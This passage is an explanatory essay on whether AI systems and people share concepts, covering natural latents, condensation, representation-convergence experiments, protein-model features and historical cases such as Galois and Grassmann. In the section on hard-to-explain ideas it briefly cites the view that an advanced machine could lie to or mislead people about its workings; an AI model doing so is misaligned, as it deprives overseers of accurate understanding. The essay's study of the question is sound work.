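Suppose a room is equally likely to be warm or cool, and many thermometers each show the right answer 80% of the time, with independent errors. Alice's variable is the true state of the room, and X₁ and X₂ are two batches of readings. We assume that the batches are exactly independent given Bob's variable, so ε_med is 0.

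| Readings in each batch | Uncertainty after one batch, in bits | Most that Bob's variable can leave, in bits | Guaranteed accuracy of a guess from Bob's variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.44 | No better than chance |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 76% |
| 25 | 0.0017 | 0.0034 | 99.8% |

Bob could describe the room by the speeds of its air molecules, or in terms nobody has ever heard of. If his description accounts for the relation between the batches, and each batch has 25 readings, we can use it to tell whether the room is warm, with at most about one mistake in 600.

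The guarantee disappears when each batch has only one reading. Alice thinks the state of the room influences both thermometers. Bob has no concept of the room's temperature. He thinks the first thermometer is equally likely to show either answer and the second agrees with it 68% of the time. Both give "warm, warm" and "cool, cool" a probability of 34% each, and each mixed result 16%, so no number of such pairs could show which of them is right. Bob's variable is the first reading, which matches the room's true state only 80% of the time, so there is no exact translation.

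No other choice of variable would have worked for Alice, because the two observations have no exact natural latent. All four combinations of readings can occur, so the only thing you could work out with certainty from either reading alone is a constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the readings tend to agree.

Whether translation is guaranteed depends on how much evidence of a concept there is in separate places. Wentworth and Lorell give the temperature of a gas as an example. Once a gas has settled, any moderately large part of it reveals the temperature, and the details of distant parts are otherwise almost unrelated. Something similar holds over time when part of a system is conserved and the rest gets thoroughly mixed. If you stir milk into coffee, the swirls soon disappear, but you can work out the amount of milk from the cup either now or in five minutes.

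They also suggest why different minds might learn these variables. A natural latent is the smallest variable that fully explains how the observations are related, so a system with limited capacity would have a reason to store it. It is also the largest variable that you could learn from each observation separately. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* illustrates this with 2,000 rolls of a loaded die, where the loading is the most you could learn both from the first thousand rolls alone and from the second thousand alone. These properties are a plausible reason to expect shared concepts, but the theorem doesn't prove that a trained network will store the smallest variable when a larger one would work too.

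### A weaker condition and a computer-checked proof

A temperature with endless decimal places can't be a natural latent in this sense, because no finite number of readings determines every digit. It may still satisfy a weaker condition, in that once you know one large batch of readings, a second adds almost no information about the temperature. Variables that meet the weaker condition are called stochastic natural latents, and those that meet the stricter one are called deterministic. Deterministic latents give the clean guarantee of translation, so it would help to know that whenever a stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one does too, such as the temperature rounded to the nearest degree.

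Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved in 2025 that a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one, until Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an error. In August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell had a proof that the proof-checking language Lean accepts. Lorell (2026), *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, describes the result: if a stochastic natural latent has a total error of ε, there is a deterministic one with a total error of at most C × ε, where C is the same for all finite cases. Lorell's first value for C was 1,771. Others soon lowered it to 698 and then 96, and showed that C can't be less than about 1.95.

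The size of the constant C matters in practice. If the stochastic error is 0.001 bits, a C of 1,771 allows an error of 1.8 bits, which is more information than the answer to a yes-or-no question contains. A C of 96 lowers the limit to about 0.1 bits. Another Lean proof covers any number of observations, with a limit that depends on that number. Lorell hasn't written out the original proof in prose and hopes for a simpler one, because the current version is sound but barely explains why the result is true.

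### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but a world-model contains many concepts, some broad and some narrow. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, proposed in 2025, deals with whole collections of concepts. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it by analogy with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible, with no limit or penalty on how much the clerk reasons.

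Suppose the questions are about conditions in three rooms. Each answer has two parts: whether the building's heating is on and whether that room's window is open. All four facts are independent and equally likely to be true or false, so each takes one bit to record.

| How the notebooks are organised | Bits fetched for one room | For two rooms | For all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete notebook for each room | 2 | 4 | 6 |
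| One compressed notebook for everything | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One for the heating and one for each window | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Only the third arrangement reaches the minimum every time, so it is a perfect condensation. It has a separate entry for the heating because all three answers depend on it. The second arrangement, in which the four facts could be scrambled together, would be enough for ordinary compression.

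Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same questions must correspond. For any group of questions, the notebooks relevant to the whole group together contain the same information in both arrangements. Someone else's notebooks might be worded differently, but the information about the heating would still have to be in the notebooks that apply to all three rooms. An approximate version of the result holds for arrangements close to the minimum.

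The match between individual variables can be looser, but Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, expects a one-to-one match when there is plenty of evidence for each variable and different variables affect clearly different sets of observations. His example is a collection of loaded dice, where each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice. If there are enough observations and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones, any good description should have one variable for each die.

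Two equally good summaries of a random walk, which goes up or down by one at each step, however, need not match entry by entry. You could record the walk's position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on, while someone else could choose different moments. None of your entries would correspond exactly to one of theirs, but a few of theirs would determine each of yours quite closely. For something like a picture of a tree, where the position of a branch partly reveals the position of the trunk, it isn't yet clear what kind of match to expect.

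Natural latents are roughly the simplest case of condensation. You can turn a natural latent into a condensation by putting it in a notebook tagged with every question and putting the rest of each answer in its own notebook, which at most doubles the error. You can also turn a good condensation into a weaker kind of natural latent by combining all the notebooks that are relevant to more than one observation in a group. Recovering this weaker latent might take all but one of the observations, instead of any single one.

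Some data have no good condensation. For example, if you toss two fair coins, you can ask how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two of the answers are independent, so they have no common information to put in a shared notebook, yet together they determine the third. With a separate notebook for each answer, someone who asks all three questions has to read three bits, although two would be enough. If you keep only the notebooks for the two coins, someone who asks whether they match has to read two bits to get a one-bit answer. Demski points out that this kind of relation can rule out even approximately perfect condensation.

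The result also depends heavily on the rule that visitors may ask several questions at once. If they could ask only one at a time, a complete notebook for each room would do as well as the third arrangement, and there would be no reason to separate out the heating. Demski finds the set-up artificial and would like a theory that trades off the effort of fetching information against the space needed to store it. According to Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, the version that uses actual text instead of probabilities gains nothing from recording how biased a coin is, because each toss takes at least one written digit however predictable it is. Grouping several tosses into one question fixes this, but then the concepts depend on how someone chose to group the tosses.

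### What the agents must already share

Both theories assume that the two agents already share something. Alice and Bob need to agree on what the two observations are, but a person with a camera and a machine with a radio telescope may have no observations in common. Condensation needs a shared list of questions, though Demski notes that the agents only have to agree that these questions exist, not on all the answers. Still, if the machine's most important questions are ones that nobody has thought to ask, a theorem about the shared list doesn't cover them.

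Agreement on the probabilities is a stronger assumption, and the formula for errors doesn't relax it. Suppose Alice expects a type of breakdown on one day in a million and Bob expects it on one day in a thousand. Their forecasts for tomorrow are almost the same. But if Alice's variable includes 10,000 bits of detail about any breakdown, and one of the two observations doesn't reveal that detail, the average uncertainty is 0.01 bits by Alice's probabilities and 10 bits by Bob's. Small disagreements about rare events can therefore make a large difference to the uncertainty. A version of natural latents based on the length of programs, instead of probabilities, handles such disagreements better.

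Neither theory settles what Quine's speaker meant. A variable for "a rabbit is present" and one for "undetached rabbit parts are present" always have the same value, so they count as one variable in a theorem about information. If translation means predicting how the speaker will use the word, treating them as one is good enough for ordinary rabbits. The two readings could still give different predictions in a case that neither model covers.

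### When the machine predicts better

An advanced machine would presumably predict some things better than people do, so we can't assume that both agents give the same probabilities. Part of the guarantee still holds, because the proof above needs only two conditions: Alice's variable can be worked out from either observation, and Bob's variable makes the observations independent. If both are true under the machine's probabilities, the accuracy of Alice's predictions doesn't matter.

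Suppose that the thermometers also flicker faintly whenever the building's lift is running, and that only the machine has noticed. The two batches of readings now have something in common besides the temperature, so people's model of them is wrong. But each batch still shows whether the room is warm. Any variable that explains everything the batches have in common must therefore also determine whether the room is warm, so the human concept of a warm room can still be recovered from the machine's better model. Wentworth and Lorell similarly argue that if an old scientific theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory explains everything that relates them, the old theory's natural latents carry over to the new one.

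The theorem doesn't guarantee a translation in the other direction for the machine's lift variable, because nothing in people's model determines that variable. Only the machine has this concept, but you could explain it to a person in a sentence. Translation can still be possible where the theorem doesn't apply.

Better predictions can also show that one human concept covers several different things. On Earth, a spring scale and a balance with standard weights give the same result, so "heaviness" seems to be a single quantity. On the Moon, the spring scale shows about a sixth as much, while the balance reading doesn't change. Physicists replaced the old concept with two, mass and weight. If a machine's model covers situations in which our usual ways of recognising something give different results, it may have several concepts in place of ours, none of them an exact match. An instruction that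 relied on the old concept would then be ambiguous, much as de Blanc feared.

Other concepts were never redundant. Someone's words, behaviour or brain scan may not fully determine how much pain they are in, and many of the things people care about most may be similar. The approximate version of the theorem allows for some uncertainty, but the guarantee gets weaker as the uncertainty grows.

### Can anyone find the translation?

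The theorems show that a translation exists but don't limit how hard it is to compute. In principle, Bob could store the room's state as the product of two enormous prime numbers, with the last digit of the smaller prime showing whether the room is warm. The product determines the answer, but nobody without the primes could work it out in a reasonable time. Condensation has the same gap, because it doesn't count how much reasoning the clerk does. In the discussion of *Condensation*, one sceptic complained that such mathematical theories rely on questionable assumptions and leave out something as important as the amount of computation required.

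You can get around this if the model can generate observations from its internal state, as it would need to do to make predictions. You could set the model to the state you want to translate, have it generate a batch of thermometer readings, and see what most of them show. For a natural latent, nearly every batch generated from that state would give the same answer. You wouldn't have to decode the state, so even the prime numbers would be no obstacle, provided the model itself can use them with little computation. This works only for concepts that people already know how to recognise in observations. You could use it to find "warm" inside the model, but not to explain an unfamiliar concept.

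The guarantee also concerns the information a model contains, not how the model uses it. By definition, you can calculate a natural latent from either observation, so a system that merely stored its thermometer readings would contain the room's temperature without having anything one could reasonably call a concept of temperature. To show that a network uses the concept, researchers would still need interventions of the kind that worked on the Othello board. The theorem is more useful for things that nobody has observed yet. If a machine's internal state explains how two future observations will be related, people could in principle read a familiar concept from that state before making either observation.

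Even a perfect mathematical translation may not help people much with a concept that only the machine has. If the machine's variable is natural, it is a function of things people already represent, but that function could be a table with millions of entries. Wentworth and Lorell accept that two agents who want to communicate would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents. Whether trained networks share many natural latents with people is an empirical question that can't be settled by the proofs.

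## Do trained networks share concepts with people in practice?

Trained networks share many everyday concepts with people, such as "animal" and "vehicle", but they agree less on finer distinctions, and there is much less evidence of agreement in science. Many experiments on this question compare networks with each other instead of with people. They are still relevant because if networks trained on very different data learn the same concepts, those concepts probably reflect something about the world that people could have noticed too. The networks may also agree because people produced all the data, by taking the photographs and writing the captions.

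### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs, data and training goals are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners know objects only by their shadows, which in this analogy correspond to data such as photographs and captions.

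Huh and colleagues compared an image network with a language model using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Because each network's axes are arbitrary, they compared neighbours rather than individual entries. For each picture, they found the ten others that the image network represented most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly. If three pictures in the first list have their captions in the second, the score for that picture is 0.3. The average over all the pictures is called the mutual nearest-neighbour score, and two unrelated networks would get about 0.01.

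Language models that predicted text better tended to have representations more similar to those of the image networks. Among 78 image networks, those that did well on many tasks also resembled each other more than the weak ones did. But the highest similarity score between a language model and an image network was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that indicates strong similarity.

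They had three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also proved that it happens in an idealised case, where networks learn which events tend to occur close together. The similarity that such a network assigns to events a and b is

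similarity(a, b) = log( P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ) + a constant

Suppose that thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of moments and together in 0.5%. If they were independent, they would occur together in only 0.01%. The ratio of these two probabilities is 0.005 / 0.0001 = 50, and its natural logarithm is 3.9. The probabilities are the same whether a network receives pictures of the events or words for them, so networks trained on either learn the same similarities. The proof requires every kind of data to capture each event completely, but a caption can't convey everything about a solar eclipse, and a belief in free speech is hard to photograph.

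### Labels without a dictionary

If the concepts in one system relate to each other in the same way as the concepts in another, you can match the two sets without any translated examples. For example, researchers could compare people's ratings of how similar four things are with the measured similarities between four unlabelled features in a network.

| Pair of human concepts | Similarity | Pair of features | Similarity |
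|---|---|---|---|
| Car and lorry | 0.9 | A and C | 0.88 |
| Cat and dog | 0.8 | B and D | 0.79 |
| Dog and car | 0.4 | B and C | 0.42 |
| Dog and lorry | 0.3 | A and B | 0.31 |
| Cat and car | 0.2 | C and D | 0.19 |
| Cat and lorry | 0.1 | A and D | 0.12 |

A and C must be the two vehicles, because they are the most similar pair, which makes B and D the two animals. B is closer to the vehicles than D is, so B is the dog and D is the cat. C is closer to the animals than A is, so C is the car and A is the lorry. This is the only one of the 24 possible ways to assign the four labels that fits.

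The method fails if the relations are symmetrical. If people considered cats and dogs equally similar to each vehicle, the table wouldn't distinguish B from D. De Blanc's corridor had the same problem, because its left and right ends were interchangeable without shared sensors. A feature with no human counterpart wouldn't get a label either, although its similarities to the labelled features would show roughly where it belongs.

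Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator between the embeddings of different models. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text, and different embedding models produce incompatible lists. The researchers used a million texts for one model and a million different texts for the other, so the translator never received the same text in both forms. They trained it to produce outputs that resembled real embeddings from the other model, returned to the original when translated back, and preserved the similarities between texts.

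For most pairs of models, over 90% of translated embeddings were closer to the correct embedding than to any of about 8,000 alternatives. The translators were trained on questions and Wikipedia passages, and most also worked well on tweets. But on medical records, the success rate fell from 99% to 60% for one pair and from 84% to 1% for another. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues had to choose the best of several attempts. Since all the models had learned from human writing, the results show that relations alone can be enough to match two similar systems, but not that they would be enough for a machine that represents the world very differently.

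A small dictionary makes it easier to translate between models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated a direction for each word, the change in a model's activations that most promotes that word in its output. They then used 1,446 words, which didn't include "dog" or "elephant", to fit a rotation from a text-only language model to a model that can also process images. They subtracted the "dog" direction from the "elephant" direction, rotated the result into the second model, and added it to that model's representation of a photograph of a dog. The model then answered that the picture showed an elephant.

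The translated direction had the expected effect, which is better evidence than a similarity score. A similar rotation worked for image classifiers that had never received text, so training on pictures with captions can't explain the whole result. But the method starts from words or named classes, so it can't find a concept that has no name.

### Comparing models with people

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people directly. The researchers used 4.7 million judgements in which a person had picked the odd one out of three objects, drawn from a collection of 1,854. They gave the same sets of three to GPT-3.5 and an early version of Gemini. Gemini received pictures, while GPT-3.5 received only written descriptions. For each set of answers, they used a program to find the 66 dimensions,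 such as "food-related", that best predicted the choices.

| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted correctly from the dimensions (chance is 33%) | 57% | 63% | 64% |
| Dimensions that one label clearly explains, out of 66 | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| Dimensions that match a human one, out of 66 | 31 | 42 | – |

A match meant a correlation above 0.4, which is a low bar because that accounts for only 16% of the variation. But many of the dimensions without a match are easy to understand. The models had separate dimensions for frozen treats and for livestock, where people's choices reflected broader groups. Gemini had a dimension for insects that combined the human dimensions for animals and for disgusting things. The models lacked the human dimensions for red, black and tubular objects, which is unsurprising for a model that received no pictures.

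A network's dimension can be easy to label and still match the human one poorly. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) found that image networks relied mostly on visual properties, whereas people relied mostly on meaning. On closer comparison, many of the networks' dimensions only approximated the human ones they had appeared to match. For example, an image network might group tools partly by their shiny metal surfaces and so leave out a wooden mallet.

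### How much of the agreement is real?

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that several common similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even if the networks have nothing in common. Wider layers make accidental matches more likely. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and counting only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data.

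After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by nearest neighbours. The paper concludes that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place things.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned even the agreement on neighbours. The ten nearest pictures out of 1,024 are roughly the nearest 1%, so two networks can agree just by putting cars near other cars. In a larger collection, the image network may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When they increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score for one pair of networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008.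 That is still far above chance, but two image networks, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. The score between vision and language was stable only if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, which makes it a test of broad categories again.

Short captions partly explain why image networks agree less with language networks than with each other. Koepke and colleagues used Gemini to write longer descriptions for another set of pictures. Agreement between image and language networks rose as the descriptions lengthened, but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between image networks. Networks of each kind represent fine detail consistently, but the two kinds arrange it differently.

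Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) partly defend the hypothesis in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*. They found that ability and agreement are still linked in newer language models if the captions are accurate and informative. With careful human-written captions, the correlation between a model's score on a test of general knowledge and its agreement with an image network was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after the researchers shortened the captions to a tenth of their length. The agreement itself was above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between networks of the same kind. But they used 1,024 pictures at a time, so their results don't resolve the objection about fine detail.

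A label such as "dog" should therefore carry over between networks fairly reliably, but a finer one such as "a nervous dog about to run" may not. The comparison may understate how much networks share with people, though, because people learn from both sight and language. In the odd-one-out experiment, the model with access to pictures matched more of the human dimensions.

### Right answers from different concepts

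Similarity scores average over many ordinary inputs, so they can miss cases where a network's concepts differ from people's. The clearest cases are adversarial examples, such as a picture of a dog that has been changed too slightly for people to notice but that a network classifies as a cat. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks only on altered pictures like these, so that to a person the training set was full of dogs labelled "cat". The new networks still recognised ordinary, unaltered cats much better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that are useful for telling cats from dogs, even though people don't use them.

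The orbit study by Vafa and colleagues shows the opposite case, in which a network predicts well without a concept that people have. Their method, which they call an inductive bias probe, is meant to show which concepts a system uses by giving it a few examples of a new task and observing how it extrapolates. A physicist who knows the forces at a few points in an orbit can work out the rest, because Newton's law makes the force depend on the masses and the distance. The network couldn't do this, and Vafa and colleagues concluded that it had learned separate rules that worked only for particular tasks.

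The network's failure doesn't make its concepts alien, since Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits very accurately by treating them as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them with gravity. A network that only has to continue an orbit has little need for the concept of force. More data doesn't seem to be enough, as *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the concept did not appear even with 20 billion tokens of training data. That paper looks for the cause in inductive biases, the preferences for some patterns over others that come from a network's design and training. If it is right, changing the design might help more than making the network larger.

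### Concepts nobody has annotated

Scientific models are the hardest test, because the people checking them don't know all the right concepts. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden ones. In 2024 Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on one of these models, ESM-2. In a single layer, they found up to 2,548 features that matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites, but at most 46 individual neurons that did. Other features responded to coherent patterns that matched no annotation in the database they used.

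An unannotated feature could be a discovery, a gap in the records or an artefact. One of Simon and Zou's features tracked the Nudix box, a pattern biologists already knew, but the feature was also active on a protein that their database didn't list as having one. Another database listed the protein as having one, which confirmed without a new experiment that the feature had exposed a missing annotation.

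Establishing a new concept takes more evidence. Suppose a feature is active on the same short stretch of amino acids in 200 proteins that no database connects. The proteins might be close relatives that inherited the stretch, or laboratories might have added it, as they often do to make proteins easier to purify. Researchers could rule out some of these explanations by checking unrelated proteins and natural sequences. They could also retrain the autoencoder from a different seed, and train another on a copy of the model with random weights. If the feature reappears in the retrained autoencoder but not in the one trained on the random-weight model, it more likely reflects something the original model learned.

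Even then, they would know only that the pattern helps to predict amino acids. The decisive test is a laboratory experiment. If changing those amino acids stops the proteins from binding to some molecule, and changing similar ones nearby doesn't, then the feature corresponds to something that matters in biology, and people could name it after what it does. Without such an experiment, an unexplained feature is weak evidence that the model represents something biologists don't know about.

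Huh and colleagues don't expect their hypothesis to cover systems like protein models. A protein model has one narrow task, so it may do best with shortcuts that would be useless for other tasks.

### Does scale close the gap?

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) rejects the view that the gap between machine and human concepts will close as models grow, which it calls "automatic convergence". Supporters of this view point out that language models have gone from barely coherent paragraphs to good poems and working code within a few years. They infer that the models must have acquired many human concepts along the way and that larger ones should acquire the rest. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the gap may seem to narrow while machines approach human ability, but they expect it to widen again once machines surpass people and do things that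 nobody knows how to do. They also expect adversarial examples to persist, along with cases where changing one meaningless word in a prompt completely changes the response.

The experiments give limited support to the optimists. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, agreement with image networks no longer rose with ability as measured by reasoning and knowledge tests. Murphy and Brostow found that language models from different families became more similar as they grew to about a billion weights, after which the similarity levelled off. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reported that larger image networks classified pictures better but didn't consistently agree more with human judgements of similarity, whereas networks trained on more varied data did.

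The training goal also seems to matter. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained networks learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if their data show the same world and their training pairs connect the same states of it. When a language model was trained in a way that met these conditions more closely, it agreed with vision models better than ordinary language models 660 times its size did. The levelling off may therefore be a limit of next-word prediction rather than of networks in general.

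The pessimists' argument is also incomplete, because a machine can surpass people without new concepts. It may just apply familiar ones faster and to more cases, as a pocket calculator does when it multiplies. A new concept may also be easy enough to teach. Grandmasters, for example, learned some of the concepts used by the chess program AlphaZero.

Optimists and pessimists are partly measuring different things. Suppose people have 100 concepts in some field, and a machine has 60 of them plus 40 of its own. A later version has 95 of the human concepts and 400 of its own. The machine would then have 95% of the human concepts, up from 60%, so the optimists would be right that it understands people better. But people would have only 19% of the machine's concepts, down from 60%, so the pessimists would also be right that people understand less of the machine. People mostly need the first percentage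 to be high to give a machine instructions, and the second to be high to check its reasoning.

### Three kinds of concept

Which way things go probably also depends on the kind of concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay by Del Rivo, distinguishes perceptual, theoretical and specialised concepts. (Del Rivo uses "alien" for concepts very different from ours, including ones that people might learn with effort.)

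Perceptual concepts cover things like dogs, chairs and the colour red. A weak system may classify dogs by confused cues, and a stronger one by features closer to those people use. Del Rivo doubts that an even stronger system would move away from those features again, because there may be no better way to predict what people call a dog. Natural latents are another reason to expect agreement, since many separate parts of a dog show that it is one. Optimists are therefore most likely to be right about perceptual concepts, at least for broad categories. Nearly all the evidence for convergence, including the pictures from Wikipedia and the odd-one-out judgements, is also about perceptual concepts, so we can't infer much from it about the other two kinds.

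Theoretical concepts describe the basic structure of the world, and people keep replacing them. As Del Rivo points out, physics has changed completely since the ancient Greeks, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed. Hewitt and colleagues have a stronger case here, because a system that went beyond human physics would probably need new concepts. But it might not always use them. Working out the path of a cannonball from quantum mechanics takes vastly more computation than using Newton's laws, so even a very advanced system would have a reason to keep the older concepts for ordinary purposes. The network in the orbit study was far from going beyond human physics, since it lacked a theoretical concept that people have had for centuries.

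People invent specialised concepts for particular activities, and nobody would come up with the concept of a pawn without a game to use it in. The pressure to converge on such concepts is weak because a system with different tasks needs different ones. Del Rivo expects advanced systems to create many specialised concepts in areas that people have never thought about. The unannotated features in protein models may be an early example, since no person learns about proteins by guessing millions of hidden amino acids.

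## What does the history of hard-to-explain ideas show?

If machines have concepts that people lack, somebody will have to try to explain those concepts. People have often tried to explain ideas to audiences who weren't ready for them, and writers on AI use two invented examples of this as analogies.

In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, imagines people of the 11th century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. But if you showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, without a demonstration or explanation, they wouldn't recognise it as a good plan, because they wouldn't know the facts that make it work. Yudkowsky uses this to show that an agent with knowledge we lack could win by means we wouldn't recognise even if we glimpsed them in advance. Nobody in the analogy explains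 the air conditioner, so it isn't about whether an explanation would succeed.

In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo imagines a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a collection of electronics. People then could see that the devices work, but the physicist would have great difficulty explaining why. Del Rivo expects the same difficulty with a machine that thinks in terms of exotic physics, and adds that even if such a machine could explain itself, it could more easily lie to or mislead people.

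A demonstration would solve Yudkowsky's problem, since anyone can feel a room getting cooler, but it wouldn't solve Del Rivo's. People who know only that a machine works may not know what else it does. For instance, several early refrigerants were poisonous, and people would not have learned that by spending an hour in a cool room.

The air conditioner might not be very hard to explain to someone from the 11th century. People then knew that water stays cool in a porous jar, where some of it seeps out and evaporates. An air conditioner lets a liquid evaporate indoors, which takes up heat, and then compresses the vapour outdoors until it turns back into liquid and releases the heat. The main new fact would be that compression can turn vapour back into liquid, and a waterwheel could drive the pump that compresses it. A transistor is much harder to explain because the listener must first learn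 about electric charge, atoms and quantum mechanics, and each step depends on the one before. The difficulty of explaining something seems to depend more on how many steps the listener is missing than on how strange it looks.

### Galois

Évariste Galois, a French mathematician who died after a duel in 1832 at the age of 20, worked on the old question of which equations have solutions that can be written using arithmetic and roots. The solutions of a quadratic equation can always be written this way, using square roots. For equations of the fifth degree and above, no general formula of this kind exists, but some individual equations can still be solved this way.

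Galois's answer depends on rearranging the solutions. The equation x⁴ − 5x² + 6 = 0 has the solutions √2, −√2, √3 and −√3, which can be ordered in 24 ways. Only four rearrangements preserve every relation between the solutions that uses rational numbers, such as the fact that the first two add up to zero. You can swap √2 with −√2, swap √3 with −√3, do both, or do neither. You can't swap √2 with √3, because the square of the first solution would change from 2 to 3. Galois called such a collection a group, and showed that the way the group breaks down into smaller ones determines whether the solutions can be written using roots.

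Galois submitted this work to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in January 1831. The two referees, Siméon Denis Poisson and Sylvestre Lacroix, reported in July that they had made every effort to understand it. *The Bicentennial of Evariste Galois* quotes their verdict that it was "neither clear enough, nor sufficiently developed" for them to judge its rigour. Galois had written too briefly, and he had also changed what counted as an answer. The referees expected a condition they could check from the equation's coefficients, but he gave one about relations between the solutions. Ehrhardt (2010), in *A Social History of the “Galois Affair” at the Paris Academy*, looks for the meaning of the dispute in how mathematicians of the time learned and practised algebra, and in how institutions decided whom to take seriously.

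The mathematician Joseph Liouville obtained Galois's manuscripts in 1843, filled about 25 pages with notes as he worked through them, and published them in 1846. Ehrhardt (2010) found in the Academy's archives that Liouville had turned to Galois's work partly for arguments against his great rival, Guillaume Libri.

Galois's ideas remained hard to understand after they were published. Joseph Serret, who had attended Liouville's lectures on them, admitted in his 1849 algebra textbook that he hadn't fully understood them, and gave a fairly complete account only in the 1866 edition. Augustin-Louis Cauchy had also been writing about the same objects under a different name, "systems of conjugate substitutions", which was another obstacle. Camille Jordan brought the two approaches together in the 1860s, and in 1870 he published a 667-page book that he described as merely a commentary on Galois.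 Mathematics students now commonly learn the theory in a single university course.

### Grassmann

In 1844 Hermann Grassmann, a schoolteacher in Stettin, published his *Ausdehnungslehre* ("theory of extension"). He wrote in the foreword that geometry describes space, which is already given in nature, and that there must be a purely abstract branch of mathematics with similar laws. This abstract theory need not be limited to three dimensions.

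One of its results is a formula for how flat spaces meet:

dim(U + W) = dim U + dim W − dim(U ∩ W)

Here U and W are flat spaces through the same point, U ∩ W is the part they share, and U + W is the smallest flat space that contains both. Two different planes in ordinary space have two dimensions each and together span three, so they share 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 dimension, which is a line. If two planes in four dimensions span all four, they share 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 dimensions, which is a single point. People can't picture two planes meeting this way, but they can work out the result by subtraction. Interpretability researchers rely on the same mathematics when they treat a feature as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

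Hardly anyone read the book. The mathematician August Möbius, one of Grassmann's strongest supporters, declined to review it. *The Unity of Logic, Pedagogy and Foundations in Grassmann’s Mathematical Work* (Lewis, 2004) quotes him as saying that he had tried several times and had always been "stopped by the great philosophical generality". According to MacTutor's online biography, *Hermann Günter Grassmann*, another leading mathematician, Ernst Kummer, thought one of Grassmann's later essays had good material but was deficient in form, and this judgment ended Grassmann's hopes of a university post. *The Scientific Spirit in England* (Merz, 1906) reports that the publisher's remaining copies of the first edition ended up as waste paper.

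The book has a forbidding opening. Before developing the theory, Grassmann divides all of mathematics into four branches, according to whether its elements are equal or different and whether they arise in separate steps or continuously. In 1862 he published a new version that left out this material and used the familiar sequence of definitions, theorems and proofs. MacTutor reports that it did no better than the original, which suggests that presentation was not the only obstacle. Rowe notes in *On the Reception of Grassmann’s Work in Germany during the 1870’s* that few German mathematicians knew either version well even in the 1870s.

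Two other obstacles probably remained. Lewis argues that Grassmann's contemporaries largely used "philosophical" to mean what we would now call the abstract foundations of mathematics, so they lacked a way of thinking that later became normal. They also had little reason to make the effort, because mathematicians could already solve most of their problems by other means. In 1840 Grassmann had used his methods to simplify the theory of the tides in a 200-page examination essay, and the examiners passed it without noticing what was new. His ideas spread once people such as Giuseppe Peano, Felix Klein and Élie Cartan had uses for them, and they are now part of linear algebra, which many students learn in their first year at university.

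Grassmann complained that a reader can follow every step of a rigorous proof without seeing where it is going, and reach the conclusion without understanding it. He wanted to put readers in the position of the discoverer "in the most favourable case", so that at each point they could see what to try next. His distinction between following a proof and understanding it is close to the difference between the two analogies. A checked proof shows that a theorem is true, much as a cool room shows that an air conditioner works, but the reader may still not know why.

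### Bears in Novaya Zemlya

Galois and Grassmann wrote for experts, whereas the psychologist Alexander Luria studied people who had never been to school. In 1931 and 1932 he led expeditions to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, where the Soviet state was collectivising farms and opening schools. Luria writes in *The Making of Mind* that his team talked with villagers at length, often in tea houses or around campfires, and then introduced problems that resembled local riddles.

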